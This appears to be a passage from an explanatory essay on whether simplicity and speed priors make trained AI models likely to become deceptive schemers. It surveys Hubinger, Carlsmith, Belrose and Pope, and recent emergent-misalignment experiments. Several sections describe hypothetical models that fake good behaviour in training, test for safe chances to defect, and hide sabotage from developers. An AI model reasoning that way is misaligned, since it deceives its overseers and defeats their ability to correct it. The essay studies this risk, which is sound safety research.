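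This is hard to turn into a proof because the two parts may not be separable. As in cryptography, a daemon could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on an efficient method of constructing it.

One commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will answer after thinking for n steps, where n is at most 100. A circuit could chain 100 copies of a one-step simulator and add a selector that picks the output of the nth copy. Leaving out the selector and always using the last copy makes the circuit smaller. The smaller circuit is still correct on every possible training input if the simulated person never uses the extra steps to change an answer on those inputs. On other inputs, the person could use the extra steps for something else. This shows that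 a minimal circuit can misbehave, but the task required it to simulate a person.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a more general construction.

1. Take a set of tasks, each with its own situations, possible actions and scores. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on this set works by searching for a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then running it.
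2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of the originals at random, with equal chances, and then continues as that task would.
4. Any circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the originals. If it scores 9, 6 and 9 on three tasks, for example, both numbers are 8.
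5. The smallest circuit that scores at least B on the large task is therefore the circuit from step 1. It sometimes faces the task on which it is deceptive, so the minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

A commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception or search, so replacing "deceptive" with any other property would give the same kind of conclusion. Hubinger agreed that the proof is very general, but said that the account of search makes the proof's assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on how plausible those assumptions are.

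The second assumption rests on the fact that the fastest search doesn't always find the fastest policy. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a toy search that starts one new program in each round and runs every program already started for one more step. If program 10 solves the task in 1,000 steps, it finishes in round 1,009. If program 5,000 solves it in 20 steps, it finishes in round 5,019. The search returns program 10 because it starts so much earlier, even though it takes 50 times as many steps. A circuit under pressure to be small could contain a search like this, and the policies it finds would not be under the same pressure. If the search favours short programs, it has the same problems as a simplicity prior.

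The first assumption is harder to defend. Critics asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could store the right policies. Hubinger answered that it probably would store them for a small number of problems, but that a table grows with the number of problems. If each stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning algorithm takes a billion, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than a million problems. But a circuit might instead combine well-chosen rules of thumb, which could grow much more slowly than a table. The construction therefore undermines any claim that minimal circuits are always safe, but it doesn't show that the minimal circuit for any real task is deceptive.

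### Penalties for time and size

A speed prior takes weight away from programs that run for a long time. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced the original version. In Xu's description, it adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

weight ≈ 2^-(length + log2 time) = 2^-length / time

This penalty is mild, adding about 40 bits for a trillion steps and about 200 bits for running a universe for 10^60 steps. A fast predictor made of thousands of separate rules about cameras and weather could easily be more than 200 bits longer than the program that runs the universe. Xu thinks a speed prior might reduce the agents' share, but a universe with very fast agents could still dominate.

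A circuit prior instead gives each circuit a weight that falls with its number of gates. Unless there is a shortcut, a calculation of 10^60 steps needs at least on the order of 10^60 gates, so a simulated universe gets negligible weight. Circuit priors also penalize lookup tables more than speed priors do, because a circuit must include gates for every entry, while a program can read one entry and ignore the rest.

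Several researchers hoped that such penalties would also prevent deception in ordinary models, since a deceptive model must use computation to decide when to defect. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, argued for this approach and favoured penalizing average rather than maximum running time. If the limit is 1,000 steps and most inputs need only 200, a model could use the other 800 steps on those inputs to plan a deception. Under a penalty on the average, every extra step increases the penalty.

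*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares two ways a model could deceive. The first model has a fixed test for whether it is still in training, such as checking whether anyone has found the factors of a very large number. The test may be quick, but describing it takes extra bits. The second starts with only a simple goal and works out each time that it should behave well for now, which saves bits but takes extra time. An honest model needs neither the test nor the repeated reasoning, so a penalty on both description length and computation time might favour it. The honest model could still receive a larger penalty if its goal takes many more bits to describe.

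A time penalty could also help with getting a model to report what it knows honestly. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) discusses a proposal of this kind. A reporter that imitates human answers has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question, while an honest reporter can look up the answer in the model. The honest reporter may therefore be faster, though the imitator might be simpler to describe.

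The unsolved problem is how to make an inner search prefer fast policies too, which Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee." One suggestion is to count the inner policy's running time in the training penalty, so that training also changes searches that produce slow policies. This would help only if the penalty applied to the search as well as its output, and nobody has shown that this would be enough.

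In his 2024 exchange with Belrose, Hubinger said he had once thought a circuit prior might remove deceptive alignment but no longer thought so. He added that finding a prior that reasonably rules it out seemed "quite out of reach to me currently." He was speaking of idealized priors, which Belrose thinks don't apply to neural networks.

### Two different dangers in a trained network

The original argument fails at step 1 for a network that answers in one forward pass. Even if each generation of the Game of Life took only one level of computation, the largest Gemma 3 model could run fewer than 12,000 generations in one pass, and about 100 million while writing 10,000 tokens. Both numbers are far too small for intelligent life to evolve from a short starting pattern, and the grid would also have to fit in the model's memory.

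A network could store an agent directly in its weights, without simulating the history that produced it. But the agent's program was short only because it described a universe's laws and computed everything else from them. Storing the agent directly could take billions of bits, which would remove the advantage in step 6. A model with outside tools could run longer simulations, but it would have to run them on real computers, and it isn't obvious why training would favour such a slow method.

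Because training produces only one network, a malign hypothesis with 10% of the weight would not influence every forecast the way it would in a mixture.

A trained network can still contain a goal-directed process for ordinary reasons. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Hubinger calls a model that itself performs optimization a "mesa-optimizer" and the objective it pursues its "mesa-objective." The term refers to the whole network, not something separate inside it. If the delivery robot compares routes and picks the one that best serves some objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. Training could produce such a robot because planning helps it deliver parcels.

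| | Agents in a simulated universe | Learned goal-directed process |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution inside a universe that a short program runs | Weight changes that improve performance in training |
| Computation required | Enough to run a universe until intelligent life appears | Enough to compare some possible plans |
| Reason for good behaviour at first | To keep the program's weight in the prior | The goal leads to reward, or the model is scheming |
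| Effect of a fixed runtime | Rules it out in practice | Limits how much planning fits in one pass |

Evidence about one of these dangers is often weak evidence about the other. Belrose and Pope object that networks look nothing like Christiano's universes. This is a good argument against expecting a network to simulate such a universe, but a network could be a schemer without simulating one. A proof that the universal prior is malign would also not show that schemers are likely in trained networks, because the proof would be about programs that networks can't run.

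Christiano's own concern about networks doesn't require simulated universes. He argues that fitting a network uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalize in ways that people wouldn't endorse. It may generalize worse on some kinds of questions than on others, and an agent with a simple goal might never need to answer the kinds it handles worst. Such agents could have an advantage over systems that try to do what people want.

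A review posted under Xu's essay describes another way simulated agents might matter. A capable AI system could conclude by reasoning alone that it is probably in a simulation, and then try to please whoever is running it, without having to simulate anyone in detail. According to the review, this requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses framed in terms of the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate what other civilizations want. The reviewer therefore thinks this kind of reasoning could also affect speed priors and neural networks. Matolcsi (2024) similarly argues that the Solomonoff part of Christiano's argument is not essential and that a more general argument can replace it.

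Another commenter doubted that such reasoning would control a system that learns as people do, because people attach their motives to concrete things and very few would harm their families over an abstract argument about simulators. The reviewer answered that people already do counterintuitive things because they believe gods would otherwise send them to hell. Both observations concern human motives, so neither is strong evidence about a trained network. This danger also appears only after training has produced a system that reasons well and acts on its conclusions, so it can't explain how the system got its goals.

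### Hubinger's hope and Belrose's doubt

Hubinger and Belrose discussed the network prior in autumn 2023, in the comments on Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose saw no reason to think this prior is malign or especially biased toward deception. She thought a preference for simple functions was, if anything, good news for alignment. By "simple" she meant something like low frequency, where a function's outputs change slowly as its inputs change.

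Hubinger strongly disagreed with the claim about good news. He said that essentially all of his hope for neural networks' biases came from "them not being like an actual simplicity prior." Belrose answered that she did not mean Solomonoff's prior and would be shocked if networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether the bias that trained networks do have is reassuring, though neither claimed that networks inherit the universal prior. The low-frequency bias that Belrose described, and that she and Pope later cited as evidence against scheming, would be much less reassuring if deployment looked very different from training, because even a slowly changing function can give different outputs for very different inputs. Hubinger's hope also requires more than a bias that differs from Solomonoff's prior, since a different bias could still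 favour harmful goals.

Another participant suggested that gradient descent would remove misaligned parts of a network because a model can't easily protect them from being updated. This is plausible for parts that increase the error. But a successful schemer performs as well in training as an honest model, so the error alone creates no pressure against its goal. A speed prior would add some pressure by penalizing the schemer's extra reasoning. Ordinary training of a fixed architecture doesn't, because every forward pass on inputs of the same length performs the same operations whatever the weights are. The extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it uses capacity that the network needs for its task or requires larger weights, which weight decay would shrink.

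## How many bits a goal adds to a model

Step 4 of the argument about learned goals is that capable models with different goals are otherwise much alike, so the simplest model is the one whose goal has the shortest description. In section 4.3 of *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but thinks the advantage is tiny compared with everything else a capable model has to store. Whether a tiny advantage matters depends on how much weight the prior gives to small differences in length.

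### Three meanings of simplicity

Carlsmith complains that people discussing this topic rarely explain what they mean by "simple". One meaning, which he calls re-writing simplicity, is the length of the network's algorithm when written in a language such as Python. This is close to K, and it depends on the language just as K depends on the reference machine. Carlsmith isn't sure when that dependence matters.

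Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity, which is measured roughly by how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing a programming language. Parameters are also limited in training, so an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity.

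He sets aside a third meaning, trivial simplicity, in which "simple" just means "probable". If everyone in a town of 1,000 is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simple in this sense because about half the residents are men. Schemers could also be simple in this sense because there are so many possible schemers, even if each one's algorithm is long.

Carlsmith also questions whether the usual justification for simplicity applies to goals. A preference for simple explanations works well if patterns in the world tend to be simple. But a goal isn't an explanation, so there is no true goal for it to match unless there are moral facts. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect of favouring simple explanations, but the success of simple explanations doesn't show that it does.

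### Hubinger's comparison of three models

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the fullest version of the argument that schemers have simpler goals. Hubinger divides a model into a world model (its knowledge of how the world works), a search procedure for finding ways to achieve an objective, and the objective itself. He assumes that training is varied enough that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what the developers want. The Christ, Luther and Pascal models therefore need essentially the same world model and search procedure, so only the lengths of their objectives differ, and Hubinger compares the shortest objective for each.

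A Christ has to store everything the developers want. A Luther stores only a rule for finding out what they want, but a reliable rule can be hard to specify. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if the first thing the duckling sees is a person. A Pascal can have any long-term objective, such as collecting stamps. It uses its world model to work out what the developers want each time it runs, so it doesn't have to store this in its objective.

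Suppose the shortest objectives take 300 bits for a Christ, 60 for a Luther and 20 for a Pascal. If the developers then train for something more complicated, the first two figures might rise to 600 and 90, but the Pascal's would stay at 20. Hubinger therefore expects training to favor deceptive models once the training objective is complex enough, though he doesn't know by how many bits. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome a 10-bit advantage with something like an ensemble, but might have to redesign training to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

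Carlsmith points out that what the developers want may be simple. If they only want the model to collect gold coins during each training episode, a schemer's goal can't be much shorter. He notes that Hubinger and others have said elsewhere that minimizing next-word prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

### Concepts the model already has

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simple goal instead of a more complicated one, such as following instructions honestly and helpfully. He assumes that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

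Even this estimate is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to know what its developers reward and imitate it. The saving is limited to the extra bits needed to make the model pursue a concept it already represents. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more mental machinery than pursuing pleasure.

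Hubinger sometimes describes such a goal as a pointer, a short instruction to pursue something in the world model. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, so 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to the intended goal would take about 50 more parameters than the shortest possible pointer, or one twenty-billionth of the model's trillion parameters.

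Current models seem to have the necessary concepts. A common example of a badly learned goal comes from a simple game-playing agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. But a model can understand a goal without adopting it. Hubinger's Pascal, a hypothetical deceptively aligned model, understands the developers' goal perfectly but has a different one.

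Carlsmith also describes a strange prediction of the view that training selects very strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path it takes. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers that try to maximize hydrogen, even if it was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that goals connected with training are easier to adopt, but then the goal the developers intended would be easier to adopt too.

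### The shared world model cancels

Suppose two models have the same world model and search procedure, which together take W bits, and their goals take a and b bits. Under the universal prior, their relative weight is

2^-(W + a) / 2^-(W + b) = 2^(b − a)

W cancels out, as the shared parts did in Hubinger's formal argument. If b is 10 bits larger than a, the first model is 1,024 times as likely as the second. This holds whether W is a thousand bits or 16 trillion, the size of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters.

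A 50-bit difference in goal length takes up one twenty-billionth of the capacity of Carlsmith's model, but by the same calculation it makes the shorter goal 2^50 (about a million billion) times as likely under the universal prior. So someone who accepts that each extra bit halves a model's prior weight can't dismiss the length of a goal because it is small compared with W.

Carlsmith doesn't take for granted the premise that SGD selects models with probability proportional to their simplicity. If simplicity matters because a model can use spare parameters to get more reward, the fraction of capacity saved is a sensible measure of the benefit. In the simplified formula used earlier for compute budgets, the loss due to limited size is 1/√N for a model with N parameters. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion reduces that loss by about one part in 40 billion, which is unlikely to affect which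 goal is selected.

### When a 10-bit lead stops mattering

The cancellation fails if one goal requires more bits in the rest of the model than the other does. Suppose W is a billion bits and one goal is 10 bits shorter than the other. If the model with the shorter goal needs 100 more bits elsewhere, which is only one part in ten million of W, that model is 90 bits longer overall.

Variation between world models doesn't change these odds by itself. If each of a thousand possible world models can be combined with either goal, the total weight of each goal is the same sum over world models, multiplied by 2^-a or 2^-b. The sum cancels in the ratio, so the odds are still 1,024 to 1. The odds change only if the extra bits are associated with one of the goals.

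Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may need extra parameters for reasoning about reward and about when to defect. Hubinger answers that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer description, because it works out its conclusions each time it runs instead of storing them in its weights. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* points out that a schemer's goal must also extend far enough into the future that it values what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than what it could achieve before. Wheaton thinks such a goal is unlikely to develop in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from internet text. If this longer horizon takes 12 bits to specify, the schemer's 10-bit lead becomes a 2-bit deficit, or odds of 4 to 1 against it. Hubinger, however, regards extending a goal's horizon as a simple change.

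Pointers can remove the lead without changing W. If every concept has a 50-bit address, every goal adds 50 bits to the model, however complex its concept, so no individual goal has an advantage. The odds then depend only on how many goals of each kind would work.

But addresses may differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi is entry 125,355. If the address of entry n is about log2 n bits long, pleasure's address is about 4 bits and wabi-sabi's is about 17, which makes pleasure more than 8,000 times as likely. He also supposes that the developers' intended goal is entry 12,634 and that some goals that lead to scheming are among the first 100. Even entry 100 would be about 126 times as likely as the intended goal. Carlsmith considers this the best form of the simplicity argument for scheming, but he doesn't think we should rely heavily on the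 database picture. Nobody knows whether networks have anything like addresses, or whether the easiest concepts to point to would lead to scheming.

A network's prior might also follow description length only approximately, with an error that grows with the size of the model. Bushnaq's incomplete proof, for example, multiplies description length by some factor above 1, and W still cancels if the factor is the same for both models. But if W is a billion bits and the factor is 1.5000001 for the model with the shorter goal and 1.5 for the other, the difference adds 100 bits to the first model, far more than its lead. An error this small would be very hard to detect. However, two models that share nearly all their weights should also share most of the error, so a large total error doesn't necessarily change their ranking.

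Finally, such small differences may not affect the outcome of training even if they affect the prior. Carlsmith says they could be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training or how much space the model has to write out its reasoning. Suppose these choices shift the odds between two goals by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 bits. A goal with a 10-bit lead then stays ahead in only about 63% of training setups. With a standard deviation of 3 bits, it stays ahead in more than 99.9%. The million small networks trained on digits suggest a standard deviation closer to 3 bits, but they may be a poor guide to large models.

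### The cost of thinking about training

A schemer saves bits on its goal but has to do more reasoning, of which Carlsmith lists three kinds. The schemer must work out that behaving well in training serves its goal, and it must keep checking whether it could safely defect. It may also sabotage its developers' work while they still control it, which requires hiding what it has done. He thinks the first is probably easy. The second could be hard for a model only slightly more capable than people if the developers regularly set traps, since it would have to tell real opportunities to defect from fake ones.

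To compare the extra computation with the savings in parameters, he imagines a network that can take 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the schemer uses 0.1% of its computation on the decision. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the computation matters more.

Answering the question from these percentages requires a rule for trading steps against bits. Schmidhuber's speed prior divides a program's weight by its running time, so taking 10,000 steps instead of 9,990 is equivalent to adding log2(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits, to the program's length. A schemer with a 10-bit simpler goal is therefore still favoured by more than 1,000 to 1. If each extra step halved the weight instead, the ten extra steps would exactly offset the 10-bit advantage. Ordinary training of a fixed architecture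 applies neither penalty.

A model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of reaching it again each time, but the stored conclusion would take up parameters, much as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that SGD might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, and the model would then no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for opportunities to defect is harder to store because it can change.

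Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but he doubts that developers can make much use of this difference. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in which larger models first do better on new data, then worse around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then better again. In the translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that fit the training data did worst on new data. He treats choosing the smallest model as a preference for speed and concludes that this preference leads to poor generalization. But the smallest model also has the fewest parameters, so the same result could count against a preference for parameter simplicity. Carlsmith mentions another objection, from Rohin Shah, that current language models don't fit all their training data.

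Carlsmith also considers whether pursuing a task for its own sake makes a model better at it. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get money to make paperclips. The first might develop better habits and a better eye for bricks. Carlsmith finds the comparison interesting but too speculative to rely on much.

### Models without a separate goal

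All these calculations assume that a goal is a distinct part of the model with its own length. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls the view behind this assumption goal realism. Belrose and Pope's alternative, goal reductionism, treats a model as a collection of habits that different situations trigger.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and in its pond small black dots are nearly always flies. Natural selection can't distinguish a frog that wants flies from one that wants black dots, because both catch the same food. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that the frog has no exact inner goal for selection to identify.

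The delivery robot's two goals raise a similar puzzle, but the difference between them has practical consequences because the two robots sometimes choose different doors. The reductionist view therefore leaves open the question of how the robot will behave, and it makes a and b harder to define. Suppose the robot's behaviour comes from 500 habits, and a robot that follows the light differs from one that goes north by 2 bits in each habit. The total difference is 1,000 bits, even though the goals differ by only a few words in English. Some habits may take fewer bits in the first robot, and others may take fewer in the second.

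Hubinger calls the division of a model into three parts a simplification. He says that the clean version of his story is almost certainly false, and he expects a mixture of the different kinds of model. The calculation might still be useful for a model that can take on many objectives, since such a model must somehow represent the current one. A language model that follows instructions does something like this with the objective in its prompt, though its more lasting tendencies could be spread throughout its weights.

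Belrose and Pope also give a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can do something very simple on new data, such as always giving the same answer. By the argument's logic, it should be simpler than a network that generalizes, and training should prefer it, but that conclusion is false. This parody is weaker than their parody of the counting argument because the overfitting network still has to store the training answers, whereas a schemer can work out how to behave in training from knowledge that every capable model needs. But it does show that a comparison of simplicity has to include the whole model.

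### Measuring the cost of a change

Recent experiments offer a way to measure how much information it takes to change a trained model's behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters fixed. They added an adjustment built from fixed random matrices and trained only 13 numbers, which controlled how much of each matrix to use. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%.

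Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, about one 600-millionth of the size of the original model. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates. They note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, so the update probably drew on skills the model already had.

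The experiment tested maths rather than goals, but it makes Carlsmith's view of pointers more plausible. If a few hundred bits can make a model use its existing skills more effectively, redirecting it towards a concept it already understands might take similarly few. The difference between two goals would still matter, because if one redirection took 200 bits and another took 208, the universal prior would favour the first by 256 to 1. Researchers could look for the smallest update that produces each of two goals, although the size of an update isn't the same as the probability that training finds it.

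Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to comparing goals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general" fit the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. According to an earlier summary of the work, the researchers obtained the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to the model's answers in other areas.

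This is good evidence that training can favour one of two dispositions that fit the same data. It doesn't show that the preference follows program length, though the general disposition has the shorter description in English. Experts who tried to predict the result failed, so intuitions about which behaviour is simpler may be a poor guide. A commenter suggested that a general change of personality is easier to learn because it applies to every input, whereas a narrow behaviour has to depend on the topic. The commenter also noted that scheming doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a single general disposition to game training can produce different behaviour in different situations.

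Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before it was trained on harmful examples helped to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning-rate schedules to reach other solutions, but none clearly produced a better-behaved model that fitted the harmful examples equally well. These results suggest that the number of bits a new disposition adds depends on the model's existing representations, as the pointer account implies.

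But some of the measured effects may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After equalizing the lengths without changing the meaning, the researchers could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly. If answer length can change the outcome this much, a difference of a few bits between two goals would be hard to isolate.

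None of these experiments measures a schemer's long-term goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the development of unwanted long-term goals as the most uncertain step towards deceptive alignment. At that time, researchers had examples of models that learned the wrong goal, but none of those goals were long-term.
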